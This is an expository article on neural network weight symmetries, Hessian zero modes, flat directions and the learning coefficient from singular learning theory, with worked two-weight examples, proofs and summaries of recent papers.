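# Weight symmetries, flat directions and the learning coefficient of neural networks

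## Parameters, functions and ways to measure degeneracy

A neural network is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, but that count is a poor measure of how complicated a trained network is, because many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Some of this redundancy comes from the architecture, the fixed structure of the formula, and is present whatever the weights and inputs are. Researchers call this kind a symmetry of the weights. The rest comes from the particular weights that training arrives at, or from the data. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, measures the total redundancy with a single number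 called the learning coefficient.

### Many weights, one function

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input by b and then by a. The function depends only on the product ab, so the weight settings (a, b) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−6, −1) all give f(x) = 6x. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call the map from weight settings to functions the realization map, and the set of all weight settings that give a particular function the fibre of that function. The fibre of f(x) = 6x is the hyperbola ab = 6. The fibre of the zero function is a cross formed by the two axes a = 0 and b = 0.

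For any nonzero number c, the transformation (a, b) → (ca, b/c) leaves the function unchanged. These transformations form a group because applying two in a row gives another of the same kind, c = 1 changes nothing, and 1/c undoes c. Under Zhao and colleagues' strict definition, a symmetry must preserve the output for every transformation in the group, every weight setting and every input. The architecture alone guarantees such a symmetry, which is called a generic symmetry.

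The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the group's transformations can take it to, and its stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. The orbit of (2, 3) is the whole hyperbola ab = 6 (positive c gives one branch, negative c the other), and only c = 1 leaves the point unchanged. Where the stabiliser is trivial, as it is here, the action is free. Where the stabiliser is finite or discrete, the action is locally free, and the orbit still has the same dimension as the group, which is one in this example. Every c leaves the origin (0, 0) unchanged, so its stabiliser is the entire group and its orbit is a single point.

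Treating each orbit as one point produces the quotient. Away from the axes, the quotient is the set of nonzero values of ab, one for each function, so one number replaces the two weights. On the axes, the fibre of the zero function splits into three orbits: the a-axis without the origin, the b-axis without the origin, and the origin. No rescaling factor c takes (5, 0) to (0, 5), though both give the zero function. Zhao and colleagues describe the quotient as a space in which each point represents a unique function, and they call a symmetry group complete when it connects any two points in the same fibre. By that definition, the rescaling group is incomplete even for this network. The axes have zero area in the plane, but singular learning theory is largely about such exceptional sets.

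Practical networks have larger versions of this symmetry. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes two standard ones. The first is discrete and consists of reordering the hidden units of a layer. The second is continuous and applies when the activation is a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, study a matrix form that occurs in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network weighs some parts of its input against others. Two d × k weight matrices A and B affect the attention scores only through the product ABᵀ, so replacing them with Aξ and B(ξ⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible k × k matrix ξ, leaves the scores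 unchanged. When d = k = 1, this reduces to the two-weight network.

### The loss, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix

The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w fits. In the statistical setting it is the average of −log p(y|x, w), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output y. The population loss L averages over the whole data distribution, the training loss Lₙ over n examples. Subtracting the minimum from the population loss leaves the excess loss, K(w). Suppose the outputs are y = x plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and the inputs have mean square one. For the two-weight network the excess loss is then

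K(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²,

which is zero along the whole hyperbola ab = 1.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On that hyperbola its rows are (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is called a zero mode. Here it is (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve. A flat direction is one along which the loss does not change at all. The zero mode here corresponds to a flat direction if one follows the curve, but a zero mode does not always do so. For example, x⁴ has zero second derivative at its minimum but increases on either side of it.

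The other eigenvalue equals 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the curvature differs by a factor of fifty between two points that represent the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this dependence on scaling has undermined complexity measures that rely on the Hessian.

The Fisher information matrix describes how sensitive the model's predicted distribution is to small changes in the weights. It is the average of the gradient of log p with respect to the weights times that gradient's transpose. In the example, its rows are (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is zero at every (a, b). It equals the Hessian on the hyperbola ab = 1, but generally not elsewhere.

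Lau and colleagues call a statistical model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) counts regular models as singular too and calls the rest "strictly singular".) Most classical results assume a regular model. Lau and colleagues also remark that the weights with a degenerate Fisher matrix form a set of measure zero. That cannot be right for an architecture with a continuous generic symmetry. In the two-weight network, for example, every weight setting is degenerate.

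### The learning coefficient

Since curvature fails where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, Watanabe's theory uses volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights, in some region around a minimum, whose excess loss is below a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

with C a positive constant. The exponent λ, always a rational number, is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Simple cases need only school geometry:

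| Excess loss | Where it is below ε | V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | interval of half-width ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| x⁴ | interval of half-width ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| x² + y² | disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 1 | 1 |
| x²y², in the square from −1 to 1 | neighbourhood of a cross | 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |

A smaller λ means a larger low-loss region at small ε. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval for x⁴ is a hundred times as long as the interval for x². In the last row, the low-loss region lies along both axes, and the area near their crossing adds the logarithmic factor given by m.

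In the regular case, all d weights contribute a square term and each adds one half, so λ = d/2. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume in this case as proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which breaks down when the determinant is zero. The determinant is zero for the two-weight network with target slope 1, whose low-loss region is a strip around the hyperbola. Within a small disc, the strip keeps its length while its width shrinks like ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. This is lower than the regular value of 1 by half the dimension of the orbit. With target slope 0, the excess loss becomes ½a²b², which matches the last row of the table up to a constant, and at the origin λ = 1/2 with m = 2.

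At that same origin every second derivative is zero, so taking half the Hessian's rank as the learning coefficient λ wrongly gives 0. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that half the rank is correct if N_free of a network's N degrees of freedom have no effect on the loss and all the others enter it as squares. In that case, λ = ½(N − N_free). If the loss is quartic in some direction, or the set of minima crosses itself, half the rank is only a lower bound.

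To compute the learning coefficient λ, one changes to coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), up to a positive factor, and the volume element is a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist in each patch. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and the multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in one patch. For example, substituting x = u and y = uv into x² + y² gives a loss of u²(1 + v²) and a volume element of |u|, so h = 1, k = 1 and λ = 1, the same value that the area of the disc gives. Few people can do this calculation for a real network, and nobody knows the exact λ for most architectures, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a minimum.

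Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent for a small ball around one minimum w*. The global coefficient is the smallest local one among the best weights. For m = 1, the LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss weights when the tolerance halves. The LLC also avoids the problem with a² + b² above, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes near w* by factors that lie between two positive constants, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

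### Free energy and model comparison

The learning coefficient earned its place in statistics through Bayesian model comparison. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ(w) over weights, and after n examples weighs each setting by φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)). The integral of that expression over all weights is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs under the model as a whole. Its negative logarithm is the free energy F, and the model with the lower F is the better supported. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues derive, is

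F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The volume law makes the formula plausible. Weights whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, so the integral is about exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n). By the volume law, V(1/n) is about n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the terms above.

In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. In a singular model λ replaces d/2, so Bushnaq and colleagues take 2λ as the effective parameter count. For example, on data with slope 1, the BIC penalty for the two-weight network is twice that for the one-weight model f(x) = θx. The correct penalty is ½ log n for both, to leading order, because the second weight adds no freedom to the function.

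The formula also implies that a region of weights with a higher loss can have the lower free energy when the number of examples, n, is small enough. Suppose one region's loss is 0.001 higher than another's, but its learning coefficient is 5 lower. Its free energy is lower as long as 0.001n is less than 5 log n, which holds up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, the region with the lower loss has the lower free energy.

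The learning coefficient λ depends on the function, how it is parametrised and the data distribution, so it does not measure how simple a task is in itself. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, purely because w is raised to the eighth power.

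Ordinary deep learning fits most of the theory's conditions poorly. The theory describes Bayesian learning, and Lau and colleagues say that the LLC's role in what a network prefers to learn is rigorous only in that setting, though they suspect that it carries over to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges many differences between Bayesian inference and modern training and treats the link as an analogy. The proofs also assume that the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights, which ReLU violates because it has a kink. Lau and colleagues describe such assumptions as sufficient but not necessary. Another condition, relatively finite variance, holds automatically when some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but they say it is unclear whether it holds for real data.

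The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of large n, or equivalently of small ε. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c small. The exponent looks like 1/4 at coarse tolerances, where the quartic term dominates, and is 1/2 at fine ones, where the quadratic term dominates. The change comes around ε = c⁴ (misprinted in the paper as c^(1/4)), where the two terms are equal. For c = 0.1, this is a tolerance of 0.0001. Which exponent matters depends on how small a difference in loss one cares about, so Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count at a stated tolerance.

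Finally, w* has to be a minimum of the population loss, but networks in use have often not finished converging. Even at a minimum, if the fit is imperfect, nearby weights may have equal loss but compute different functions. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid both problems with what they call the behavioral loss, the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original trained network. This loss is zero at the original weights, so they are always a minimum.

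### Three kinds of degeneracy

Degeneracy is any freedom to change the weights without changing the loss. It matters which weights and which inputs this freedom exists for. Hitchcock and Hoogland divide degeneracies into "global" and "local and data-dependent" ones. The second group combines dependence on the weights with dependence on the inputs, which are worth distinguishing.

A generic symmetry holds for all weights and all inputs. The rescaling of (a, b) is one.

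Parameter-specific degeneracy exists for all inputs, but only at special weights. At the origin of the two-weight network, for example, the orbit is a single point, yet the function stays zero for every x as one moves along either axis. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in larger networks, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

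Data-dependent degeneracy needs special weights too, and disappears when the inputs change. Take f(x) = a·ReLU(bx) with b positive, and data in which every x is negative. The output is zero on all the data, and both weights can vary freely as long as b stays positive. One positive input ends the freedom. Inactive ReLU units in general can fall on either side of the line: a unit with zero incoming weights and a negative bias is off for every possible input, while a unit whose threshold lies just beyond the range of the data is off only for that data. (Zhao and colleagues use "data-dependent symmetry" for something else, a group action that is available at every weight setting but whose transformations vary with the batch of data.)

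The learning coefficient does not distinguish between the three, because V(ε) includes every nearby weight setting with low enough loss, regardless of why the loss is low.

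## How a continuous symmetry creates flat directions and zero Hessian eigenvalues

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the Hessian's zero mode is tangent to the hyperbola ab = constant, along which the function doesn't change. Every continuous symmetry produces zero modes in this way at critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, as long as it moves the weights there. This follows from differentiating the symmetry condition twice.

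### The gradient and Hessian identities

A continuous symmetry group contains families of transformations g_t that vary smoothly with a number t and are the identity at t = 0. As t increases from zero, g_t moves the weights w along their orbit with initial velocity X(w), called the generator. For the rescaling symmetry, g_t takes (a, b) to (eᵗa, e⁻ᵗb), so X(a, b) = (a, −b).

The loss is constant along the orbit, so L(g_t·w) = L(w) for every t. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 0 gives

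∇L(w) · X(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore orthogonal to the orbit at every weight setting, not only at the end of training. (For gradient descent with very small steps, this implies conserved quantities, such as a² − b² in the example.) Since the equation holds for every w, one can differentiate it again, this time with respect to w. The product rule gives

H(w)X(w) + (∂X/∂w)ᵀ∇L(w) = 0,

where H is the Hessian and ∂X/∂w is the matrix of derivatives of X. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the second term disappears and HX = 0. Any nonzero X is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, start from this identity. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, prove a more general version, which also covers transformations that change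 the output in a known way, such as multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by one number.

A group of higher dimension has several independent generators, and each one that moves the weights in a new direction adds a zero mode. The orbit therefore adds as many zero modes as the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the stabiliser. Arjevani (2026) states this result for any critical point in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. A discrete symmetry, such as swapping two hidden units, has no generator and adds no zero modes.

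The loss L = (ab − 1)², which is twice the excess loss K from before, has gradient 2(ab − 1)(b, a), which is orthogonal to (a, −b) everywhere. Its Hessian has rows (2b², 4ab − 2) and (4ab − 2, 2a²). At the minima, where ab = 1, (a, −b) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and (b, a) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2(a² + b²). The origin is also a critical point, but every rescaling leaves it fixed, so X = 0 there and the symmetry does not imply a zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues at the origin are 2 and −2, so it is a saddle.

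Away from critical points, the extra term matters. At (2, 1) the loss is 1, and it stays at 1 along the curve ab = 2, but the second derivative in the direction X = (2, −1) is −8. They differ because the Hessian gives second derivatives along straight lines, and the orbit is curved. On the straight line (2 + 2s, 1 − s), the product of the weights is 2(1 − s²), so the loss is (1 − 2s²)², which falls as s moves away from zero. Kühn and Rosenow give an example with the opposite sign, the loss (x² + y² − 1)², whose orbits are circles. From a point outside the circle of minima, a straight step along the tangent leads further out, so the loss rises.

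If an orbit is a straight line that the symmetry follows at constant velocity, ∂X/∂w is zero and the extra term vanishes everywhere. This happens in most classifiers. Their last step, the softmax, converts the outputs to probabilities, and adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding any fixed vector to every row of the last weight matrix therefore doesn't change the predictions. For networks with two outputs and the cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p), Arjevani proves that if the final layer is fully connected and receives h inputs, the Hessian has at least h zero eigenvalues, or h + 1 if the layer has biases. This holds for any data, any earlier layers and any weights, whether or not they are at a critical point. Arjevani derives the theorem from representation theory and remarks that a more direct proof exists. Since X is constant here, the identity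 gives HX = 0 immediately, for any number of outputs.

A generic symmetry preserves the network's outputs as well as its loss, so the derivative of the outputs along X is zero. The Fisher matrix is built from derivatives of the outputs, so unlike the Hessian, it takes X to zero at every weight setting. This is why its determinant was zero everywhere in the two-weight network. For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a residual term, which is zero when the outputs match the labels exactly.

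A penalty on large weights makes the Hessian and the Fisher matrix differ further. Adding β(a² + b²) to (ab − 1)², with 0 < β < 1, moves the minima to a = b = ±√(1 − β) and raises the curvature along (a, −b) from zero to 4β. The Fisher matrix still has a zero mode in that direction, because the penalty does not change how the outputs depend on the weights. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, show the same difference in linear networks and warn against interpreting curvature from a penalty as something the network has learned about its task.

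### Zero modes and flat directions

A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss has no second-order change in that direction. A straight step along the zero mode from the minimum (1, 1) leads to (1 + s, 1 − s), where the loss is s⁴, so the loss still rises, though very slowly for small s. Following the hyperbola instead keeps the loss at zero. The loss x⁴ also has a zero eigenvalue at its minimum, but there is no curve along which it stays at zero.

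For the loss a²b², every second derivative is zero at the origin, so every direction in the plane is a zero mode, but only the two axes are flat. Along the diagonal (s, s) the loss is s⁴, and it also increases along every other curve that leaves the origin diagonally.

Conversely, a flat direction need not be a zero mode at a saddle, as Arjevani points out, where flat directions are defined as tangents to the set of weights with the same loss. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has a saddle at the origin. It equals 1 all along the a-axis, but the Hessian at the origin takes (1, 0) to (0, −2), so this flat direction is not a zero mode. At a local minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so a direction with zero curvature must be a zero mode. The zero modes at a minimum therefore include all the flat directions and possibly more.

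### Sharpness along an orbit

Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum. According to a long-standing hypothesis, flatter minima generalise better (make fewer errors on new examples) because the function they represent is less sensitive to the exact weights. But in the two-weight network, the sharpness on ab = 1 is 2(a² + b²), which has no upper limit, even though all these points compute f(x) = x and so make the same errors on new examples.

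Laurent Dinh and co-authors raised this objection in 2017. It applies to ReLU networks because, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes, rescaling a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the output. The objection rules out any law by which the sharpness of a minimum determines how well it generalises, but the two could still be correlated among the minima that training reaches, since training does not choose points on an orbit at random.

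The natural reply is to define sharpness so that it is constant along the orbit. One such measure is the smallest sharpness on the orbit, which is 4 in the example. Another measures perturbations relative to the size of each weight. At any minimum, where ab = 1, changing a to a(1 + s) and b to b(1 + t) gives a loss of about (s + t)² for small s and t. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in s and t is therefore 4 at every minimum. Such measures meet the objection, but invariance alone gives no reason to think they predict generalisation.

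The same review proposes local entropy as a resolution, which replaces curvature at a point with the volume of low-loss weights around it. This is not enough if the volume is measured in ordinary weight coordinates, because that volume also changes along the orbit. Within a small disc of fixed radius, the low-loss strip around (10, 0.1) is about seven times narrower than the one around (1, 1). The learning coefficient depends only on the rate at which the volume shrinks with the loss tolerance, and that rate is the same along the orbit.

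Zero modes are also safer to compare than sharpness. Arjevani notes that changing how one measures lengths in weight space can change the nonzero eigenvalues but not the set of zero modes.

### Exact counts for linear networks

The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and a dense cluster near zero, called the bulk. To find out how much of the bulk comes from symmetry, Kühn and Rosenow begin with linear networks, where one can count every zero eigenvalue.

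The linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x has N inputs, M hidden units and C outputs. For any M × M matrix A, multiplying W₁ by e^(tA) on the left and W₂ by e^(−tA) on the right leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. The generator of this symmetry is (AW₁, −W₂A). If the weight matrices have full rank and the inputs vary in every direction, the counts at a minimum that fits the data exactly are as follows.

| Hidden width | Zero modes | Nonzero eigenvalues |
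|---|---|---|
| M no larger than N or C | M² | M(N + C − M) |
| C < M < N | M² + (N − M)(M − C) | NC |
| M at least as large as N and C | M(N + C) − NC | NC |

For a linear network of any depth with N inputs and C outputs, the Hessian has q(N + C − q) nonzero eigenvalues, where q is the smallest layer width, including the input and output layers. This is the number of independent entries in a C × N matrix of rank q, so extra layers and hidden units that leave q unchanged add weights but no curved directions.

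The middle row has more zero modes than the M² that come from the matrices A. The other (N − M)(M − C) come from changes to W₁ that W₂ maps to zero. Such changes exist because W₂ has fewer rows than columns. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, the group of invertible M × M matrices is incomplete, meaning that its orbits do not fill the set of weights that give the same function.

### From zero to near zero in ReLU networks

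ReLU breaks most of these symmetries. To track the zero modes, Kühn and Rosenow use an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. It is linear at ε = 0 and is ReLU at ε = 1. They take a two-layer network with N = M = 20 and C = 3, which has 460 weights, and evaluate the Hessian at weights that reproduce the target function exactly, with Gaussian inputs.

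At ε = 0, the Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones. As ε grows, 20 of the zero eigenvalues stay at exactly zero, one for the rescaling of each hidden unit, and the other 380 initially grow in proportion to ε². This is because the Hessian at an exact fit is the Fisher matrix, which is quadratic in the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Along a broken symmetry direction, those derivatives are zero at ε = 0 and of order ε for small ε, so the eigenvalue is of order ε². Physicists call directions like these, whose eigenvalues are small but no longer zero, pseudo-Goldstone modes.

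The ε² trend continues to ε = 1 for almost the whole bulk. The ReLU network has 63 large eigenvalues, separated from the bulk by a small gap. Sixty come from the linear network, and three arise because ReLU outputs have a positive average. The eigenvectors in the bulk lie almost entirely in the space spanned by the linear network's 400 zero modes. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random vector would have 87% of its squared length in that space. The leading 60 or so eigenvectors have almost none of theirs there, which is stronger evidence. The pattern is weaker with a third layer. The leading eigenvectors then have about 20% of their squared length in that space, and most eigenvalues depart from the ε² trend before ε = 1.

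Kühn and Rosenow then trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 53% test accuracy, which is normal for a plain network of this type. For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without the ReLUs. They had rescaled the images so that 100 input directions carried most of the variance, and the softmax leaves nine effective outputs, so the linear network predicts 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian lay almost completely outside the linear network's zero modes. The top 5,000 eigenvectors, the most they could compute, covered 95% of the 900 predicted directions. Without the rescaling, they covered 88%, and the eigenvalues showed no break at the 900th.

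How much of this deserves the name of symmetry depends on what one counts. The comparison network has 409,980 zero modes, which divide up like this:

| Source | Zero modes |
|---|---|
| Invertible matrices between layers | 32,768 |
| Changes that a later layer sends to zero | 350,336 |
| Shift of all softmax outputs | 128 |
| Input directions with little variance | 26,748 |

The last row depends on the data. The other rows hold for all inputs, but mostly only in the linear network. The ReLU network has 256 exact rescaling symmetries, one per hidden unit, and the 128 softmax shifts, which together number less than 0.1% of its weight count. The experiment therefore supports a claim about approximate symmetry, namely that the loss of a trained ReLU network curves mainly in the directions in which the loss of a linear network with the same weights would. A small positive eigenvalue still adds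 a full one half to the learning coefficient when the loss tolerance is small enough.

The result of a smaller experiment is harder to explain as an effect of counting. Kühn and Rosenow built a linear convolutional network, which slides a kernel of 11 weights along its input and combines the results with 190 more weights. The network has 11 continuous symmetries if the input wraps around at the ends, but only one if it doesn't. In the network without wrapping, the eigenvectors of the 11 smallest Hessian eigenvalues lay almost entirely within the span of the wrapped network's 11 symmetry directions. A random vector would have, on average, only 5.5% of its squared length in that span.

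### Orbit and transverse directions

Arjevani counts the exact zero modes of the Hessian in ReLU networks and separates them into orbit directions, which are tangent to the orbits of exact symmetries, and transverse directions, which are all the others. The proportion of each type varies with the problem. In a bias-free network with 12 weights that classifies points from two Gaussian clusters, the Hessian has eight zero modes at one family of minima. Six are orbit directions, four from rescaling and two from the softmax shift, and the other two are transverse.

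In one regression problem, most of the Hessian's zero modes are transverse to the rescaling orbit. The network has three layers, with d inputs, d units in each hidden layer and one output, and the target is the sum of the positive parts of the inputs. At the minima that Arjevani analyses, the Hessian has at least d(d + 2) zero modes, about half the number of weights. Rescaling accounts for only 2d of them, and the remaining d² or more are transverse. For d = 100, rescaling accounts for 200 of at least 10,200 zero modes.

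The transverse directions arise in one family of these minima because the second weight matrix has only positive entries and receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative. The second layer's ReLUs therefore have no effect, and the last two layers act as one linear map. Those layers have d² + 2d + 1 weights but affect the function only through d + 1 numbers, which leaves d² + d free directions. The d rescalings of the first hidden layer bring the total to d(d + 2), the same as Arjevani's count. The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest, because the directions that Arjevani places outside the symmetries of the ReLU network are ones that Kühn and Rosenow would derive from the symmetries of a linear one. These directions preserve the function for all inputs but exist only for some weights, so the degeneracy is parameter-specific, although those weights fill an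 open region.

Small eigenvalues can also arise without any redundancy in the function. Arjevani shows that, for a three-layer network on the two-cluster problem, the Hessian averaged over random initial weights has an eigenvalue of order at most 1/h that occurs at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the hidden width. The eigenvalue repeats because the distribution of the initial weights is symmetric. As h grows, nearly all the eigenvalues for a single random draw then lie close to zero. Having most eigenvalues near zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence of flat directions.

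Measured zero eigenvalues can also be wrong in ReLU networks, because automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute derivatives in software, ignores the ReLU's kink at zero. For the function ReLU(x − w), it gives a second derivative in w of zero for practically every x. But if x has a standard normal distribution, the second derivative of the average over x is the normal density at w, which is about 0.4 at w = 0. Arjevani points out that averaging computed Hessians over more data does not remove this error. The error does not affect minima with an exact fit, where the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix and can be computed from first derivatives alone.

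## Why a free symmetry lowers the learning coefficient by half its orbit dimension

The loss is constant to every order along a symmetry orbit, whereas a zero mode means only that the loss is flat to second order. This exact constancy is enough to work out how a continuous symmetry affects the learning coefficient λ.

Take a network with N parameters and a minimum w* of its loss, and suppose that a continuous symmetry group of dimension g acts locally freely at w*. Near w*, one can then replace the weights by g coordinates t, which give the position along an orbit, and N − g coordinates z, which identify the orbit. The excess loss K depends on z alone, so it equals some function K̃(z), the reduced loss. K and K̃ have the same learning coefficient and the same multiplicity m. It follows that

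λ ≤ (N − g)/2,

with equality exactly when the Hessian of K̃ has no zero eigenvalue at the minimum, and in that case m = 1. A regular model with N parameters has λ = N/2, which is larger by g/2.

### The proof

A slice at w* is a small surface of dimension N − g that passes through w* and shares no tangent direction with the orbit there. Let z be coordinates on such a slice, and let t be coordinates for the transformations near the identity. Applying the transformation t to the point z gives the point in weight space that corresponds to the pair (t, z).

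By the inverse function theorem, (t, z) are coordinates near w* if the derivative of this map is invertible there. Its N columns are the g generators of the symmetry at w* and N − g tangent vectors of the slice. The generators are linearly independent because the action is locally free. If some nontrivial combination of them were zero at w*, the transformations it generates would all fix w*, and the stabiliser would contain a curve. The slice's tangent vectors span the remaining directions, so the derivative is invertible. A symmetry transformation does not change the loss, so K(t, z) = K̃(z).

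The next step is to compare volumes. The change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that depends on t and z but stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, near w*. Take a neighbourhood in which t ranges over a box of volume T, and let Ṽ(ε) be the volume of the slice coordinates z with K̃(z) < ε. The integral over t contributes only the factor T, up to these constants, so

c₁ T Ṽ(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂ T Ṽ(ε).

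Constant factors change neither the power of ε nor the power of log(1/ε), so λ and m are the same for both volumes.

It remains to bound λ for the reduced loss. At the minimum both K̃ and its gradient are zero, so K̃(z) is at most C|z|² for some constant C. The low-loss region therefore contains a ball of radius (ε/C)^(1/2), whose volume is proportional to ε^((N−g)/2), so λ is at most (N−g)/2. If the Hessian of K̃ has no zero eigenvalue, K̃(z) is also at least c|z|² for some positive c. The low-loss region then fits inside a ball of radius (ε/c)^(1/2), and λ equals (N−g)/2. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, shows that Watanabe's formula reduces to the BIC in this case. If the Hessian does have a zero eigenvalue, the loss grows no faster than the fourth power in that direction (a cubic term would make it negative on one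 side), and λ is strictly less than (N−g)/2.

The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² is an explicit example. For a > 0, set t = log a and z = ab − 1. Rescaling changes t but not z, the loss is z², and the area element da db equals dt dz. The region with loss below ε and t between −T and T is a rectangle in these coordinates, with area 4Tε^(1/2). So m = 1 and λ = 1/2, which agrees with (N − g)/2 for N = 2 and g = 1.

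Varadarajan and colleagues apply the same argument to attention matrices of full rank. A finite group has dimension zero, so g = 0 and λ does not change.

### What the reduction is relative to

A free symmetry with g-dimensional orbits lowers the learning coefficient by at least g/2 relative to N/2, the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters, N. The reduction is exactly g/2 only if the reduced loss has a non-degenerate Hessian. The comparison is with a regular model because there is no version of the network without the symmetry.

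A different comparison gives a difference of exactly g/2 in every case. Adding |t|² to the loss makes the loss increase along the orbit away from t = 0. Lin proves that when a loss is the sum of two parts in separate variables, their learning coefficients add. The |t|² term contributes g/2, so adding it raises the learning coefficient by g/2, however degenerate K̃ is. Fixing t at zero instead, which removes g parameters from the model, leaves λ unchanged.

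The Hessian of K̃ is non-degenerate when the full Hessian at w* has exactly g zero modes, all tangent to the orbit. ReLU networks can have far more zero modes than this. In Arjevani's regression problem with 100 inputs, rescaling accounts for only 200 of the 10,200 flat directions at the minima where the second weight matrix is positive. The network has 20,301 parameters, including biases, so rescaling symmetry alone gives λ ≤ 10,050.5. The volume argument applies to any smooth surface of minima, so counting all the flat directions lowers the bound to λ ≤ 5,050.5. The symmetry-corrected count N − g is therefore an upper bound on the effective parameter count 2λ at such a minimum, and can overestimate it by a factor of about two.

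A symmetry lowers λ only if it also moves the minimum. The loss x² + y² is unchanged by rotations, which form a group of dimension one, but every rotation leaves the minimum at the origin fixed. Here λ = 1 = N/2, so the symmetry does not lower λ. For (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a circle, the same rotations act freely on the minima and λ = 1/2.

### Losses with two weights

Two-weight networks are enough to distinguish the conditions. The third loss in the table below comes from the network f(x) = b(ax)^p, with p ≥ 2 and target zero, which is an example in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026). The network's symmetry takes (a, b) to (ca, c^(−p)b). Constant factors in the losses do not change the learning coefficient.

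| Loss | Minimum | Stabiliser | Reduced loss | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² | any point with ab = 1 | trivial | z² | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | (5, 0) | trivial | z² | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | (0, 0) | whole group | none | 1/2 | 2 |
| a^(2p)b² | (1, 0) | trivial | z² | 1/2 | 1 |
| a^(2p)b² | (0, 1) | finite | z^(2p) | 1/(2p) | 1 |
| a^(2p)b² | (0, 0) | whole group | none | 1/(2p) | 1 |

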